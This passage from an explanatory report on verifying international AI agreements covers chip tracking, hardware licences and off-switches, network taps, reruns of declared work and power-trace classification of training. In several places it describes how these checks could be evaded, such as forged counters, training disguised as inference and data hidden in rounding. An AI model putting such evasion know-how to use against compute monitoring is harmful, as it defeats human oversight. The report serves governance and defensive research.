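Customs records offer another comparison, because the importing and exporting countries should both record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't identify any particular shipment.

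C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched for individual shipments instead. It identified 50 that carried restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian discrepancy. The two figures cover different routes and years, but C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

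### Power, money and insiders

Electricity records could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. A 10 MW data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many other customers also have a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and a verifier would have to add smelters, paper mills and chip factories to that count. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW.

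Power records are most useful when combined with images, since a small, plain building that draws 10 MW would deserve a visit. But the verifier needs the electricity company to cooperate, and the company's records won't include a site that generates its own power.

A large purchase also leaves a financial trail. Epoch AI's cost model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so equipping a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. Shell companies can obscure the trail, and a 1 MW site would leave a much smaller one.

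People who work at a hidden site may provide better evidence of it than any instrument. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 over its misuse of customers' money, and the three people who exposed the misuse later received $83 million. Rewards are less useful where a state can stop its employees from contacting the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might talk.

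### Would tracking new chips be enough?

Because of these difficulties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to detect secret data centres. If every new chip entered a monitored facility, the authorities would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

The concentration of chip production makes finding undeclared data centres plausible, especially at two stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take about 80% to 85% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and that they used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory produced in the second half of 2025. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut processors, because phones and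 computers use them too. An inspector who counted wafers would have to separate AI chips from phone chips, while packaging and high-bandwidth memory go almost entirely to AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume that chip tracking and monitoring would be technically sufficient. They base this on the authorities being able, as a last resort, to switch off the data centre if monitoring fails and halt production if tracking fails. This shows that governments willing to take these steps could keep control, but not that the tracking or monitoring would work while the chips were running. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

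Chip smuggling shows how far current practice is from that assumption. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, enough to fill 66 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. The range is wide partly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter is, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

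Today's export controls don't follow each chip from the factory, so this record of smuggling doesn't refute the case for tracking. But the smuggled chips would already be in China when an agreement began, so the supposedly one-time search would start with a large and poorly known stock.

China's own production is a more lasting problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output but enough for 88 sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s each.

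Foreign records have covered part of Huawei's Ascend production, because many earlier chips contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile this year and rely more on the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, for processors, and CXMT, for memory. A count of high-bandwidth memory would miss about half of the 2026 chips, which use a different kind of memory, but Huawei designed those chips to run models, not to train them. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

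Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today. The factories of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC aren't secret, but outsiders cannot count the chips leaving them unless China admits inspectors. If China refused, the tracking of new chips would fail whatever the compute threshold, and the stock of undeclared chips could grow every year. The search for hidden chips would therefore fail first only if the states that make chips opened their factories to inspection.

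## Can a chip report truthfully on its own use?

Even if inspectors located every large data centre, they would still need to learn what the chips inside were doing. The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves.

Hardware that checks or restricts its own use is already common. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) cites the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised apps, and Google, which remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But Google owns those chips and wants the check to be accurate, whereas under a rule on AI the chips' owner is the party under suspicion.

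### What the mechanisms would do

The simplest mechanism is a meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists things it could count, including running time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work, are a convenient choice because they are fairly easy to count and roughly follow the number of operations in a training run. As *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out, no count of compute would show whether the result was harmful.

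A signed record of a chip's work could show which code and data a developer loaded for training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes systems that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing. Security keys in the processors sign a list of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs the code and data that the developer loads. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. However, this exposes the developer's methods to the auditor, and the developer can still do other work outside the recorded software. In theory, mathematical proofs could establish some of the same facts without special hardware, but the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI.

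A renewable licence would go further and control the chip. In James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a licence is a signed message that grants a chip an allowance of clock cycles. The chip subtracts from the allowance as it works and needs another licence when the allowance runs out. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which an unlicensed chip slows to 1% of its normal performance. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would do the work of 200. Intel already has a similar scheme that unlocks extra processor features for customers who pay.

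The fourth proposal is to limit the connections between chips, since large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. One version, from a consultation by the US export-control agency, would cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at less than 1 gigabyte a second. The H100's fastest link to its neighbours carries 900 gigabytes a second. Ansari doubts such a cap would work for long, because developers are learning to train with far less communication. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without restricting scientific computing.

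### Counters already on the chip

The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use. To turn them into a meter, a manufacturer would have to add logic that compares the readings with a licensed maximum. This is the cheapest of the three published designs for metering, because most of the circuitry already exists.

It also requires the most trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log. A verifier would therefore have to trust the operator as well as Nvidia's unpublished firmware. That may be acceptable when the operator is a cloud company that a regulator can audit, and Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic rules where providers cooperate.

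Monfared and colleagues tested whether a verifier could learn how a GPU is being used without trusting the counters. Their program sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer, which tends to take longer if the chip is busy with other work. Some puzzles use the matrix-multiplication circuits that do more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic. Others require the chip to carry out steps one after another. A separate test checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower.

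The verifier compares the average time per round with a limit. For example, if the chip should complete at least two rounds a second, the average must not exceed half a second. In the experiments, answer times shifted in recognisable ways when other jobs competed for the chip or its memory. Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as rough indicators, not as proof of use. The puzzles also consume power. At best, the method shows that a chip is busy, but it does not count the operations in a training run.

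### Thousands of licence-checking blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the licence check into the chip thousands of times over. Each "security block" controls a small but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that routes data in one direction or another. A block works as follows:

1. Its allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority.
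3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops its piece of circuitry when the allowance reaches zero.

A licence works only once, because the block will almost certainly never generate the same number again. Petrie chose a switch that turns itself off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

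Repetition protects this chip because anyone unlocking it would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them, whereas an intruder usually needs to find only one weakness in a system.

The blocks would take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 per block is tight once designers add protection against induced errors and leaked secrets, but even tripling the size of every block would bring the total to only 1.5%. The design work is the larger burden. It needs the help of the leading chip companies and can benefit only future chips.

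Petrie's main design also avoids one of the dangers Ansari raises, because the chip stores no secret, only a public key that can check licences but not create them. A verifier has to trust the factory and the licensing authority instead. A hidden flaw could disable the blocks across a whole production run, so Petrie recommends dismantling and imaging a random sample of finished chips. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could license every chip, and if someone destroyed every copy of it, the chips could never be licensed again. Petrie would therefore keep several backups and require several independent parties to approve each licence.

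Confidentiality is less certain than the small circuits suggest, because the random-looking numbers sent to the authority could hide other information. Petrie estimates that these numbers would total about 10 kilobytes, but if 10,000 blocks each produced their own 16-byte number, the total would be 160 kilobytes per chip at every renewal. Baker and colleagues' warning that a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm applies here too.

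The design limits how much the chip can compute but does not record what it computed. Petrie leaves licences for particular models, and a signed log of the work, to future research. When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had manufactured the blocks or tested them against physical attack. *WADJET* (2026) addresses the related problem of authorising whole jobs, but on accelerators with reconfigurable circuits rather than the GPUs that train frontier models.

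### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An early version appeared in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, and the British research agency ARIA later commissioned a three-part study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part, proposes housing the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through the guarantee processor. It can check them against agreed rules and sign a statement that the work complied, so the details of the work never have to leave the enclosure.

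#### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne explain how such a system could count the operations behind a model that many chips trained together. Each chip starts with its memory cleared and its count at zero. Whenever it sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate count for every chip whose work contributed to that data. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for any chip that appears in both.

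The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If B reported only a total of 3,000 and A added its own 2,000, the count would be 5,000. The log instead has an entry of 2,000 for A and one of 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. Even for a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

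The system also has to account for data from outside the cluster, which might contain the results of earlier training. An auditor could certify the data, or the system could hold it for a set period before use. If each run is limited to 10^26 operations and the system holds outside data for three months, a developer would need ten successive runs to reach 10^27. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take at least 30 months.

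The log adds up the counts from individual chips, so its total is only as reliable as those counts. Petrie and Aarne would take the counts from performance counters, the code the chip runs or its power use. The doubts about counters therefore apply here too, unless the guarantee processor can check the work independently, for example by repeating a random sample of the calculations. To keep up with one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

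#### What it would cost and whom to trust

The guarantee processor can be separate from the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising option for outside developers is to modify the network card, a replaceable part that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. But the card would miss data passing directly between neighbouring chips, which on an H100 can reach 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 on the route to the wider network. The card could also read the chip's memory, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it reads.

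Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. Encryption alone could exceed the 1–2% limit. They estimate that encrypting all traffic between neighbouring H100s would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce this overhead. Nobody has measured the slowdown on a working system.

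The verifier would have to trust the guarantee processor, its software and the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne want the processor's design to be public, so that outsiders can check randomly chosen chips against it. For rival states, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The second processor might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, so one bloc's enclosure might have to go inside the other's.

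Only parts of the design exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements, and jonathan h writes in a recruitment post that a company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne think $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system. Their estimates for the four main projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The upper budget is about a quarter of the cost of equipping a single 10 MW data centre, so money is a smaller obstacle than time and the cooperation of chip companies.

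### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari's review rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. The table shows the ratings for mechanisms that concern a chip's use, with physical inspection for comparison.

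| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Attesting a workload from a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D |
| Proving how a developer trained a model | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG reports | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation and licensing | Near-term with existing commercial features; requires R&D to withstand states |
| Off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D |
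| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Limits on connections between chips | Speculative on the chip; near-term outside it |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |

Ansari assigned the ratings alone, from literature published between 2022 and 2026. Each rating reflects the most advanced public version, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. No panel of experts checked the results, and secret work by governments or chip companies could be further ahead. However, the low rating for metering is consistent with other assessments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for example, concludes that full governance through the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

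The mechanisms would also take years to reach enough chips. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that they would then take about 4 years to become widespread. If the firms began at the start of 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments have the power to demand such features because chipmaking is concentrated. Ansari expects that concentration to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, which is too soon for even the fastest schedule, and until 2036 on optimistic ones.

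Petrie and Aarne give a slightly shorter range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, for a FlexHEG built into new chips. They allow 1 to 4 years for the design changes and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work. If engineers could easily add the system to existing machines, it might take 2 to 4 years. They wrote in April 2025 that the system would probably have to be in large-scale use by 2027 to reach its full potential, because companies were planning to build so many data centres before 2030. Each year of delay adds chips that somebody would later have to modify, replace or monitor by other means.

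### When a state owns the chips

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but when a state has to prove its own compliance, the owner is the potential attacker. The state has laboratories and may have influence over chip factories. It can also take as long as it likes, practise on some chips before altering the rest, and work without fear of its own police.

The protected environments in current chips offer little assurance against such an owner. Nvidia did not design its own to withstand advanced physical attacks, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports on research showing that attackers with physical access could defeat the protected environments of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. A signed report from one of these chips is therefore weak evidence about a government that owns the building, though it may be good evidence about a customer who rents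 the chip remotely.

Until recently, these environments were also too small for frontier training. Ansari's main reservation about the H100's version was that it could not yet cover several GPUs together. According to TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin* (2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to all 72 GPUs in a rack. A run on 20,000 GPUs would still need 278 racks and a way to connect their reports. Covering more chips also does not in itself protect them from an owner who can attack them in a laboratory.

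Better physical protection exists for smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are harder to seal because they run hot. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that cools it has to get through the barrier. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but technicians would need to open it for repairs, and a single break-in would expose every chip inside.

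#### Would visible tampering be enough?

The main reply is that tamper-evident chips and random inspections would be enough. Petrie and Aarne accept this for claims about past use, since the fear of leaving traces on thousands of chips may deter a government that wants to hide a violation. Promises about future use are harder to enforce, because a government that has decided to break an agreement openly won't care about the traces. To enforce those promises, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could remove the controls.

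Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a state has altered 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who choose 60 at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of catching the state falls to 78%. The method therefore works best for large violations, which also matter most for frontier training.

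The result depends on how reliable the seals are. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, but note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable. Tamper-evidence also doesn't protect against a flaw present in every chip when it left the factory, since every seal would be intact. To find such a flaw, inspectors would have to compare the finished circuits with the approved design, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems. They think on-chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but expect that states could get around them until there is substantial progress on these problems.

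### Who holds the switch?

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, the congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, argues for a licensing mechanism that would make smuggled chips stop working. Such a mechanism would give power to whoever can refuse to renew a licence. The bill Foster describes requires only location checks and a study of further measures.

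A government that had bought its chips legally would see the same mechanism as a threat, because a foreign authority might shut down its multibillion-dollar data centre over an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers this objection political and doubts that better engineering can remove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as their model, inspects nuclear facilities with its members' consent and cannot switch off their reactors. Ansari also warns that leading AI companies might use control over compute to hold back competitors, and that authoritarian governments might abuse it.

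The usual answer is to divide the authority among several governments. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, and urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. But if a switch turns chips off by default, it is hard to decide how many governments must sign each licence to keep them running. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, every government can license itself and the control is useless. If three must sign, three governments together can cut off the other two.

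Technical flaws could give one side the same power by accident or design. Aarne and Petrie warn against letting one bloc build the guarantee processors for another, because a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism might let the builder restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. One possible safeguard is a minimum level of performance that nobody can revoke. A high minimum would make the licence much less effective, while a very low one would offer little protection. They add that any security flaw in the irrevocable part would be impossible to repair without the chip owners' cooperation.

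The length of a licence involves a similar compromise. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. A daily licence would enforce the rule much sooner, but a broken connection or a diplomatic dispute could stop a data centre within a day.

A chip that only reports its use avoids most of this objection, since nobody can turn it off from abroad. Petrie and Aarne note that such a chip would not need compulsory updates either, because each report would identify the rules the chip had checked. The verifier would learn of a violation only from a bad or missing report, and governments would then have to decide how to respond. This may be the only version that rival states would both accept.

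## Can outside measurements show what a data centre is computing?

A chip's report on itself is weak evidence when the government being checked owns the chip. Baker and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to using the same chip to run AI work and to verify it. The chip has to run the work as fast as possible, but making it verify the work securely may require slowing it down, delaying its release or changing its suppliers. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

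Researchers have therefore turned to equipment the operator does not control, such as a power meter on the cable that feeds the chips, or a recorder on the network between them. Engineers can add these devices to chips already in use. The devices can be much simpler than an AI chip, which makes them easier for rival states to vet. But their measurements are less precise, because the verifier has to infer the computation from its side effects. Baker and colleagues think outside measurements suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

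### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues draw on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. They intend each layer, once fully developed, to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | Most detailed view of the work | Severe security problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
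| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with reruns of declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
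| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | May need no cooperation from the other state | Hard for third parties to check |

Several layers could be much stronger than one. If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a violator would escape all three only one time in eight. But the layers may not fail independently. Network taps and analogue sensors may both send data to the same trusted computers for analysis, so anyone who corrupted those computers could defeat both layers.

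The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, and each is a possible witness. Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce these numbers.

### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable or switch. Baker and colleagues outline a procedure with four steps:

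1. Inspectors install tamper-evident taps on the connections of every AI chip, or of every server. Both sides check that the taps do only what they should.
2. The taps save random samples of the data going in and out. These include kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate.
3. On secured computers, the verifier reruns some of the kernels to confirm that their instructions do what the operator claims.
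4. The verifier compares the samples with the declared work and looks for anything the declaration doesn't explain.

Nobody has yet solved the last step. The taps also have to discard most of what they read, because a server's connection can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill about 8,640 one-terabyte drives a day. Taps between servers would miss the data passing directly between neighbouring chips, as would the modified network card that Petrie and Aarne proposed. Tapping those links would mean modifying proprietary hardware. Samples from either place are useful only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys.

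*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the recorder to the data centre's connections with the outside world. A gateway there computes a hash of all traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. The operator stores the traffic, and the verifier receives only the hashes. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks the output.

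The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. If only one in ten thousand is false, the verifier needs about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

Neither the operator nor the verifier has to trust the other's processors, because splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

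The gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They note that existing network equipment processes traffic at that speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a working gateway would not reveal undeclared work whose results stay inside the building. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no other connection led out of the building.

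### Rerunning declared work

A recording shows what data moved, but the verifier still has to confirm that the declared work would produce that data. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, in files called checkpoints. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one, and repeats the training between them with the declared code and data. The result should be close to the later checkpoint. For inference (running a finished model), the verifier reruns a random sample of the prompts.

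*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make such reruns a standard check. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and a treaty body would coordinate the reruns.

Both sides must trust the place where the reruns happen. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster whose chips the verifier supplies and operates, while the prover controls the surrounding building, its communications and what people carry out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

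A successful rerun shows that the declared work leads to the declared result. The verifier also needs to know that the operator could not have produced the same records without doing the work. Researchers have proposed extra conditions for this, such as requiring the starting weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, and requiring each checkpoint to show signs of having memorised the data it has just processed. Experimental tests of these conditions are limited, and a random data order is impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns.

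### Checking work that never repeats exactly

Two honest runs of the same model can give different results because computers round their numbers, and the order in which they add those numbers can change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

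AI chips also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the chips are handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times and set to always choose the most likely token, produced 80 different answers. A verifier who demanded an exact match would therefore accuse many honest operators.

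Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each token departs from what the verifier's copy of the model would have chosen. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so their totals should differ only because of rounding.

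Suppose the verifier's copy gives its preferred token a total of 12.31 and the provider's token 12.30. Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01, but probably not a gap of 3. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest. It feeds the provider's whole answer into its copy at once, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. This is also typically three to five times faster than generating the answer.

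More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method also detected providers who had compressed the model's weights to four bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run. A 300-token batch (about 225 words) from the compressed model scored worse than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Mathematical proofs of correct inference would avoid the rounding problem, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues review needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token.

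The check is weaker when the two sides use different chips. With a mixture of A100s and H200s, Karvonen and colleagues could still detect every change they made to an 8-billion-weight Llama model within a few thousand tokens. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, they had trouble detecting the smallest change, a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. Detection recovered when both sides used H200s.

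Another approach is to remove the variation by using software that makes inference repeat exactly on identical hardware with the same settings. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software for a frontier model, with apparently little loss of speed. But a verifier who suspects the operator's chips may not want to rely on the same type. The verifier could instead imitate the chip in software, but this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, according to one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues.

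If the verifier has to tolerate rounding differences, the outputs can carry a little hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues put the limit at about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for 200,000 fully used chips. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies similar checks as a defence against weight theft. Even if every declared answer passed the check, the verifier would not know what else the chips had computed.

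### How much computation a power reading can rule out

To look for undeclared work, the verifier can compare the total computation at a site with the amount the declared work accounts for. One way is to count the hours the chips were active. Suppose an operator declares a job that took a million chip-hours at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. If the verifier thinks 50% was achievable, the job should have taken only 800,000 chip-hours, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. The operator may have used them for something else, or its software may be inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest offering honest operators technical help to reach the expected efficiency.

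Power is a more direct measure, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power reading can rule out. It defines β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity in the declared number format during the period.

Suppose a meter records 100 units of energy, and the declared work alone could have used anything from 60 to 100. Up to 40 units might then have powered undeclared work. Dividing those 40 units by the least energy one hidden operation could use gives an upper limit on the number of hidden operations. The number of operations the chip could perform in its spare time gives a second limit. β is the smaller of the two limits, divided by capacity.

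The range is wide because some operations use far more energy than others. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, the energy used per operation varied from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format had the largest effect, changing energy use by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two.

The calculated worst case for β was 1.16, even though Kimpson and colleagues assumed the verifier had already confirmed the declared work and its number format. β can exceed 1 because the chip performs some kinds of operation faster than those in the declared format. This calculation combines the least favourable value of every unknown, and those values may never occur together on a real chip, so the researchers also compared pairs of actual runs that used the same total energy. In the most extreme pair, one run did extra work equal to 41% of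 capacity (β = 0.41), so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information lowers β. Each line of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The power reading, the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and where it keeps its data, plus the energy the declared work uses in a rerun | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the parts of a language model that the researchers tested | 0.071 |
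| The chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range of its background power | 0.059 |

The biggest reduction depends on knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe it independently. Without it, a rerun leaves β at about 1. They also assume that the verifier's chips use almost exactly as much energy per operation as the operator's. With a larger difference, such as one might expect between manufacturers, the 0.34 would rise to about 0.54. The verifier also could not check the assumption about the type of hidden work.

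Even a β of 0.059 can leave room for a large training run. At a site able to perform 10^27 operations in the period under review, for example, it would leave 5.9 × 10^25 operations unaccounted for, almost six times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The verifier would need a β below 0.01 to rule out a run at that threshold. At a site with a tenth of the capacity, 0.059 would be enough.

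This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and have no β for a whole facility. They also read the energy from each chip's own counter, which they could trust in a laboratory. An outside meter would include power-conversion losses and some of the energy used for cooling, which would raise β.

### Recognising training from its electrical signature

The current a chip draws can also show what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. This method does not rely on on-chip counters, whose readings the operator's software can falsify.

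The study's 930 genuine five-second recordings covered 17 language models in training and inference, and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because power drops briefly when the chip updates the model's weights.

Another 680 recordings came from training that the researchers had disguised as inference in four ways. For each disguise, the table shows how much of the training the classifier caught when it had learned only from genuine recordings, and when it had also learned from the other three disguises. The ranges are 95% intervals.

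| Type of training | Learned from genuine recordings only | Also learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra rule for weight updates | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. The results are encouraging, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises, and a state would have time to develop others. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said that classifying work from power readings would probably be difficult against such an opponent.

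#### Comparing the current with declared work

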